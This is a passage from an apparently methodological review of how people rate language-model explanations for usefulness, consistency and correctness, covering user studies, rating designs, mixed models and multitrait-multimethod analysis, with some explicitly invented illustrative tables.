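Answers to more specific questions at the end of the study help explain why Plan-and-Solve was popular. It received the most votes for showing how the steps related to each other and for making people confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning. But only 5 of the 50 participants chose it as the easiest format for finding where the reasoning went wrong. Least-to-Most received 13 votes on that question and the plain format 10, and people did locate errors best in those two formats. People seem to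 have had some idea of which formats helped them find mistakes, but they also considered other benefits when choosing the most helpful one overall.

Lim and colleagues emphasise that Least-to-Most, which participants favoured for critical evaluation, had the highest rate of false alarms. This is weak evidence that participants judged poorly, because Least-to-Most had the same number of false alarms as Plan-and-Solve and the second-best rate of locating errors. They also warn that people trusted the preferred formats without wanting to verify them, but the average answer leaned towards verifying for every format, and Plan-and-Solve differed from the plain format by only 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

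The study has other limits. All participants came from courses taught by one researcher at one university. They searched for errors in the same problem six times, so a sound explanation could reveal what was wrong with a flawed one. The formats differed in length and detail as well as structure. For the factual questions, only Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts contained planted errors, so their results are harder to compare with the others. Participants also rated reliance and understanding on a different problem from the one with the errors, so the study can't show whether someone who rated a piece of reasoning highly was better at checking it.

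### Ratings after each answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam and answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, gave ratings after each one, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. The last column below is a new calculation from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

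| Shown with the problem | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 53.8% | 60.9% | 53% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 56.2% | 64.6% | 52% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 60.4% | 76.0% | 55% |
| Answer and argument for it | 58.3% | 75.0% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 60.4% | 67.7% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this conclusion better for one-sided arguments than for full reasoning traces, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points but of wrong answers by only about 2. Each condition had 25 people, so none of these differences is precise. Arguments on both sides were the only addition that clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers.

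Participants rated full reasoning and summaries the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, yet full reasoning tied for the highest accuracy. Their helpfulness ratings are closer to perceived consistency than to perceived utility. The two can differ because a reader may be unable to follow a long calculation but still notice something in it that supports or undermines the answer.

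People can also feel more helped than they are. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. With its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

In other tasks, ratings and performance agree well. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. A quarter of them saw only the AI's answers. The others also saw an explanation by a language model, an explanation by an expert, or the probability the AI gave to each option.

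| Support | Accuracy | AI's errors corrected | Rated understanding (1 to 5) | Rated trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 27.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| With language model's explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% | 4.40 | 4.45 |
| With expert's explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% | 3.85 | 3.80 |
| With probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% | 3.26 | 4.00 |

The language model's explanations had the highest ratings and gave the best results. The three kinds of support ranked in the same order for understanding as for accuracy, but probabilities ranked above expert explanations for trust.

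Ratings no longer matched accuracy when Cohen and colleagues gave 100 people visual puzzles. Participants rated probabilities as clearer than written explanations or heatmaps (4.42 against 3.50 and 3.43), but their accuracy did not differ significantly between these kinds of support. In a smaller experiment with 27 people, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation increased confidence but not accuracy, which was 48.8%. The results may differ between tasks because readers can check a verbal argument against the wording of a logic question, whereas a description of a visual pattern may be harder to check.

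### What usefulness ratings can predict

Overall preference is the least dependable guide to whether an explanation measurably helps people, because they can prefer one for reasons unrelated to catching errors. Asking them afterwards about one specific purpose seems to work somewhat better, though the evidence comes mainly from the votes on error location in the study by Lim and colleagues. A problem with such questions is that they rely on memory, and participants in that study had to recall six formats.

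People rely less on memory when they rate explanations after each answer, but they can't mark an explanation down for an error they missed, as they missed the planted flaws in the study by Park and colleagues. A high utility rating is therefore least informative when the explanation has misled the rater.

Perceived utility may be better at predicting whether people will use an explanation. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that preference and trust could predict whether people pay attention to an AI's explanations and follow its advice, although they did not test this. If so, ratings would matter even when they say little about accuracy, because an explanation can help only those who read it:

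average benefit = share of cases in which people read the explanation × benefit when they read it

Suppose one explanation raises accuracy by 10 percentage points when people read it, but they find it tedious and read it only 30% of the time. Another raises accuracy by 6 points and people read it 80% of the time. The average benefit is 3 points for the first and 4.8 for the second. In a laboratory test where everyone has to read the explanation, the first would score higher, even though the second would help more in ordinary use.

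## How can a study keep the three apart?

Researchers can give raters more chances to show that they can tell utility, consistency and correctness apart, since most studies so far offered few. They can also split the questions between different raters or screens, whereas many studies asked the same person every question on the same screen.

### Crossing answers and explanations

In a crossed design, each version of one feature appears with each version of the others. Some of the synthetic systems in the 2022 study came close to this by combining right or random answers with good or random facts. But a random answer was both wrong and unconnected to the explanation, so either problem could have lowered the consistency ratings.

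*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) describes an experiment in which 129 undergraduates each reviewed ten solutions to school mathematics problems, some with planted errors. This is a good way to test whether people find errors. But if an error makes both the reasoning and the answer wrong, a lower rating could be a response to either. Lim and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only right answers, but that left no wrong answers to compare.

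To separate the three ratings, a study has to vary whether the answer is right, whether the explanation shows the evidence, and whether it describes the process that produced the answer. Nobody fully knows a language model's process, but a simple program's is easy to control. Suppose a program answers the Ghanzi question by finding three areas in the text (118,000, 500,000 and 900,000 square kilometres) and picking one. One version always picks the largest and is right, and another always picks the smallest and is wrong. Raters see the three areas, the answer and an explanation in two parts:

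- **Evidence:** either the two sentences about the Kalahari or two irrelevant sentences of the same length.
- **Stated rule:** either the rule the program followed or the opposite one. If the answer is 900,000, "it picked the smallest" visibly fails to account for it.

The table gives invented predictions for raters who keep the three judgements apart.

| Answer | Evidence | Stated rule | Utility (1 to 7) | Consistency (1 to 7) | Raters accepting the answer |
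|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Relevant | True | 6 | 6 | 95% |
| Right | Relevant | False | 6 | 2 | 95% |
| Right | Irrelevant | True | 2 | 6 | 50% |
| Right | Irrelevant | False | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Wrong | Relevant | True | 6 | 6 | 5% |
| Wrong | Relevant | False | 6 | 2 | 5% |
| Wrong | Irrelevant | True | 2 | 6 | 50% |
| Wrong | Irrelevant | False | 2 | 2 | 50% |

Utility and consistency have a correlation of exactly 0 across the eight rows, so any clear correlation in the real averages would come from the raters and not from the choice of material. These results would count against separability:

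- Changing the stated rule moves utility about as much as it moves consistency.
- Changing the evidence moves consistency about as much as it moves utility.
- Both ratings fall when the answer is wrong, even though the evidence and the rule are just as good.

Some spillover is reasonable, because a rule as crude as "pick the largest" is a reason to doubt the answer. The researcher should decide before collecting data how much spillover is too much, for instance half the size of the intended effect. If changing the evidence and the rule changes neither rating, the study has failed and provides no evidence on whether the ratings are separable.

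A further condition could use a false rule that happens to fit the answer. If the largest area is also the last one in the text, "it picked the last" accounts for the answer as well as the true rule does, so raters should give both rules the same consistency score.

Each participant should see only one of the eight versions of a question. *LLM4Trust* (2026) describes a user study that dealt with a similar problem by rotation. It had twelve questions and three questionnaires, each pairing a given question with an explanation from a different language model. With eight versions of 24 questions, a researcher would need eight questionnaires. Each person would see every question once and each combination three times, and 40 people would provide five ratings of every version.

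The study would still need a separate sample of real outputs to show how often the qualities diverge in ordinary use.

### Who answers which question

Even with good material, one rating can influence the next. The usual remedies remove different parts of this influence.

| Arrangement | What it removes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Random order of statements | Any average advantage of coming first or last | Almost nothing, but one impression can still colour every rating |
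| A separate screen for each statement | The chance to compare and match scores | More time, and people still remember their earlier scores |
| One construct per person | The influence of one rating on another | Three times as many people, and no correlations within a person |
| Answer hidden while people read the explanation | Some of the influence of the answer | The utility question has to wait until the answer appears |

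*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) reports a film recommendation study that randomised the order of both the explanations and the rating statements. The study in *LLM4Trust* hid the language model's final answer to encourage careful reading, although an explanation often reveals the answer.

Rating all the criteria together can make a person's ratings substantially more alike. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, had crowdworkers rate restaurant reviews and personal profiles on five criteria, such as coherence and readability. Some tasks covered one criterion and others covered all five. For the reviews, the average variance of a person's ratings across criteria was 0.54 in the separate tasks and 0.34 in the joint ones. For the profiles, it was 0.56 and 0.40. Average scores hardly changed.

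Ito and Kashima attribute the smaller variance between criteria in joint tasks to the halo effect. Part of it arose because people also used the middle of the scale more in joint tasks, which reduced the variance between texts too. But the variance between texts fell by only 21% for reviews and 11% for profiles, compared with 37% and 28% for the variance between criteria. Separate tasks also took place on different days, so changes in a person's mood or standards could have added to the differences between criteria. Five separate ratings cost ten cents, twice as much as the same five in a joint task.

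Separating the ratings works best when it also changes what raters see. *RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) collected ratings of computer-written sentences for naturalness, informativeness and overall quality. When the same workers rated all three together on six-point scales, the correlation with quality was 0.54 for naturalness and 0.00 for informativeness. In separate tasks, it fell to −0.01 for naturalness but rose to 0.54 for informativeness.

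Novikova and colleagues suggest that this happened because raters of informativeness and quality saw the data the sentence was supposed to express, while raters of naturalness did not. Unreliable ratings may also explain the low figures. In the joint task, the quality ratings had a reliability of only 0.02, so they could hardly correlate with anything. The evidence is better for another method, in which workers scored each sentence relative to a reference sentence and to the other sentences. With that method, separating the tasks lowered the correlation between naturalness and quality from 0.28 to −0.04, although both ratings became more reliable.

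One group could judge correctness from the question and answer alone. Their ratings would show what people believe without the explanation, but wouldn't replace the correctness ratings of people who read it. People who rate only one of the three constructs should still see all three definitions, since GPT-4o separated qualities slightly better when it had the full list.

The most informative design has some people rate all three dimensions and others rate only one. If utility and consistency ratings correlate more strongly in the first group than in the second, after correcting for random error, the difference estimates how much rating them together adds to the correlation.

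### Items, training and a pilot

With several statements per construct, researchers can estimate reliability and calculate HTMT. A first draft might be:

- **Utility:** "The explanation helps me to tell whether the answer is right or wrong"; "I could use the explanation to check the answer"; "The explanation leaves me unable to judge the answer."
- **Consistency:** "The explanation gives me an idea of how the system may have reached its answer"; "I can follow how the explanation leads to this answer"; "I can't see where this answer came from."
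- **Correctness:** "The answer is right"; "The answer contains a mistake"; and a percentage for how likely the answer is to be right.

A pilot should begin with more statements than the study will keep. Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text*, started with about 40 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "simple" and "complicated", for translations and about 40 for summaries. People tried them out and said which ones helped them judge the texts, and this reduced each set to about 20. A factor analysis of ratings from several hundred people then reduced each set to eight.

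They removed adjective pairs with low communality, which is the share of an item's variation that all the factors together account for, and pairs whose loadings on two factors differed by less than 0.2. These rules can hide overlap. If a well-worded utility statement loads equally on utility and consistency, raters may not distinguish the two, and deleting every such statement would make the constructs look more separate than they are. A new group of raters should therefore test the final list. Two of the four factors for each type of text also ended up with only one adjective pair, so their reliability is hard to estimate.

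Asking raters to explain their ratings in writing can reveal misunderstandings that don't show up in the statistics. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to rate how complete an answer was and to explain each rating. Some gave the same rating for different reasons, while others pointed to the same gap but disagreed about whether it was major or minor. In a pilot of the utility item, the comment "low because the answer is wrong" would show that the rater had misread the item.

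Training should then use examples that are good on one construct and bad on another, such as a wrong answer with evidence that shows it is wrong. Pham and colleagues began with a practice text that was clearly good or clearly bad, and asked people to reconsider if they rated a good text low or a bad one high. A mixed example would better teach people to rate the constructs separately.

Too much coaching can make raters agree even when their own judgments differ. In Fu and colleagues' study of quiz questions, agreement on all seven qualities rose after raters reviewed their scores and discussed some of them. Discussion makes sense for grammar, which has accepted rules. For perceived utility, it could replace each rater's opinion with the group's, so discussion should end before the main ratings begin.

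### Levels of analysis

The same ratings can give very different correlations, depending on what the researcher compares. In this invented example, three systems each produce two explanations.

| System | Utility and consistency of explanation 1 | Utility and consistency of explanation 2 | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 3 | 3 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| B | 3 and 5 | 5 and 3 | 4 and 4 |
| C | 5 and 7 | 7 and 5 | 6 and 6 |

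The two ratings have a correlation of 1.00 when averaged by system, 0.45 across all six explanations, and −1.00 within each system. Either rating would be enough to rank the systems on a leaderboard, but someone choosing between a system's explanations would need both.

Now suppose that A, B and C are three raters who judged the same two explanations. With the same numbers, the correlation is still 1.00, but it shows only that raters who are generous on one item are also generous on the other. In the 2022 study, each person rated only one system, so it is hard to tell whether a high rating reflects a good system or a generous rater.

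A mixed model separates these influences by treating each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + explanation's quality + remainder

Suppose the variance is 0.8 for raters' leniency, 0.6 for the explanations' quality and 0.6 for everything else. A single rating from a random person then has a reliability of 0.6 / 2.0 = 0.30. If one person rates all the explanations, leniency affects them equally and doesn't change how they compare, so reliability rises to 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.50.

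*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) applied such a model to crowdworkers' ratings of 200 conversations about films. A single rating of accuracy had a reliability of 0.30, and averaging about five ratings raised it to 0.69. A simpler model with no term for leniency gave a reliability of exactly 0.00 for 17 of the 18 qualities, which Müller and colleagues attribute to differences in how lenient the raters were.

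That explanation is doubtful because their formula for the 0.30 also counts leniency as error. The two models should therefore give similar results, as they did for transparency, the remaining quality, where both gave 0.22. The zeros more likely mean that the software failed to fit the simpler model.

Researchers can study separability by modeling utility and consistency together and estimating three correlations. The correlation between the explanations' quality terms shows whether explanations that people generally find useful also seem consistent. The correlation between the leniency terms shows whether the same raters are generous on both. The correlation between the remainders shows whether a rater who scores an explanation unusually high on one item also does so on the other. A halo effect would appear mainly in the remainders, although a rater who knows the subject may have good reason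 to rate both higher. In a crossed study, the model should also include terms for the answer, the evidence and the stated rule.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) makes a similar distinction for essay scores. Trained raters' scores for different traits had correlations of 0.54 to 0.74, mostly because good writers tend to do well on several traits. With that effect removed, the correlations between what was left of the scores were 0.00 to 0.07 for one set of essays. But they were 0.36 and 0.47 when a different calculation fitted human raters and language models together, so an estimate of halo is hard to interpret without knowing which statistical model produced it.

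### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

All of these methods still rely on ratings. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several constructs by several methods and comparing all the correlations. In one of their examples, a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings were evidently more closely related to each other than to the qualities they were meant to measure.

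For the three constructs here, each rating needs a matching behavioural task:

- **Utility:** how much more accurately people judge the answer with the explanation than another group does without it.
- **Consistency:** how often people correctly predict the system's answer to a related question.
- **Correctness:** how much of a small bonus people stake on the answer being right.

Different people should do the ratings and the tasks, and each score should be an average for one explanation. The numbers in the matrix below are invented. Reliabilities are in brackets, and correlations between two measures of the same construct are in bold.

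| | Utility rating | Consistency rating | Correctness rating | Utility task | Consistency task | Correctness task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility rating | (.80) | | | | | |
| Consistency rating | .60 | (.78) | | | | |
| Correctness rating | .42 | .40 | (.85) | | | |
| Utility task | **.45** | .33 | .20 | (.70) | | |
| Consistency task | .28 | **.30** | .15 | .25 | (.65) | |
| Correctness task | .24 | .20 | **.70** | .20 | .15 | (.80) |

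Campbell and Fiske give four criteria:

1. The bold values should be clearly above zero.
2. Each bold value should be higher than the correlations in its row and column that share neither construct nor method.
3. Each should also be higher than the correlations between its construct and the others measured by the same method.
4. The constructs should be related in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher compares.

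Correctness meets the first three easily. Utility meets the second but fails the third, because its rating correlates more with the consistency rating (.60) than with the utility task (.45). Consistency fails both the second and the third, because its rating correlates slightly more with the utility task (.33) than with its own task (.30). The pattern is the same throughout, with utility and consistency always the most closely related pair. But they correlate at .60 when both are rated and at only .28 and .33 when one is rated and the other is measured by a task, which suggests that much of the overlap comes from using ratings for both.

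Small differences in such a matrix mean little. With 100 explanations, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of .30 runs from about .11 to .47. The tasks are also noisy. If 20 people judge an answer with the explanation and 20 judge it without, the standard error of the difference in accuracy can be as high as 16 percentage points. Marsh et al. extend Campbell and Fiske's framework with latent correlations, which estimate what the correlations would be without measurement error.

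The consistency task depends on well-chosen questions, because an explanation can do little to help with a question that most people already get right. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, people's accuracy before they saw an explanation ranged from 36% to 82%, depending on the type of follow-up question.

A low bold value doesn't necessarily mean that the rating is bad, because people can be wrong about whether an explanation helped them. Measuring this perception in a second way, such as asking which of two explanations people would pay to see, would help show whether the rating item measures the perception poorly or the perception is wrong.

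In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) applied these criteria to language models simulating users. They measured six personality traits by a questionnaire, by choices in described situations and by open-ended answers. In 63% to 75% of tests, depending on the dataset, measures of the same trait by different methods agreed more closely than measures of different traits. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence that the measures separate the traits, but the separation is only partial, since at least a quarter of the tests failed.

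### Merging, separating and dropping

A high correlation alone isn't enough reason to average two ratings. These rules are stricter:

- **Average them** if their correlation is about as high as their reliabilities allow, they respond in the same way to every change in the crossed design, and no intended use of the results treats them differently.
- **Report them separately** if the evidence or the stated rule moves one much more than the other, or if they predict different behaviour.
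- **Drop an item** if people misread it in the pilot, give nearly everything the same score, or answer it unlike the other items for its construct. A result that the researcher dislikes is no reason to drop it.

In the film study, ratings of accuracy, usefulness and transparency fell into one cluster of correlated qualities. Müller and colleagues therefore recommend a small core of dimensions for rating finished conversations. This is reasonable for ranking them, but the study didn't vary the three qualities independently, so the cluster doesn't show that people can't distinguish them. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) reports a more extreme example, a rubric for business software whose nine dimensions had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.98 across ten products. The paper recommends separate scoring sessions or specialist panels, along with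 specific evidence for each dimension, before anyone relies on the nine scores.

A study can test what merging ratings would lose by comparing how well merged and separate ratings predict an outcome. *Beyond Unidimensionality* (2026) reports that the first principal component of football players' ratings predicted an expert overall rating poorly, while the full set of ratings accounted for 81% of its variation. But the overall rating was calculated from the separate ones, so the full set was bound to do well. For explanations, a fairer test would be whether separate utility and consistency scores predict people's decisions about new answers better than the average of the two scores does.

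Researchers can also report a score for each dimension alongside the average, so that readers can use the average and still see the separate scores. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) analyses human ratings of three criteria both separately and as one average.

### Ranking without averaging

Pareto-front ranking orders systems without requiring the researcher to decide how much each quality matters. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The first front contains every system that no other system dominates. The researcher then removes those systems, finds the next front among the rest, and repeats until every system is in a front.

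Schuff and colleagues ranked their fifteen systems in this way on six human measures: utility, consistency, correctness, usability, mental effort and time. Eight systems, including the one with random answers and gold facts, were on the first front, six on the second and one on the third.

The first front contains so many systems mainly because there are many measures, and each one is another chance for a system to beat its rivals at something. The table shows a new calculation of the expected size of the first front for fifteen systems if their scores were unrelated and had no ties.

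| Number of scores | Systems expected on the first front |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 12.8 |

Real scores are usually correlated, which makes the front smaller. With only the published averages for utility, consistency and correctness, HGN and the system with gold answers and gold facts are the only two of the fifteen systems that remain on it. The system with random answers is no longer on the front because HGN scores higher on all three.

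Schuff and colleagues recommend adding measures only when there are enough systems to compare. They also warn that a developer can get a system onto the first front by improving a single score. Chance can also put a system there, because the method ignores the size of differences. The system with gold answers and facts stays on the front only because its correctness average is 0.1 higher than HGN's. Treating differences within the margin of error as ties would prevent such a small lead from deciding a system's rank. Printing the separate averages beside the fronts would show readers how far apart the systems are.
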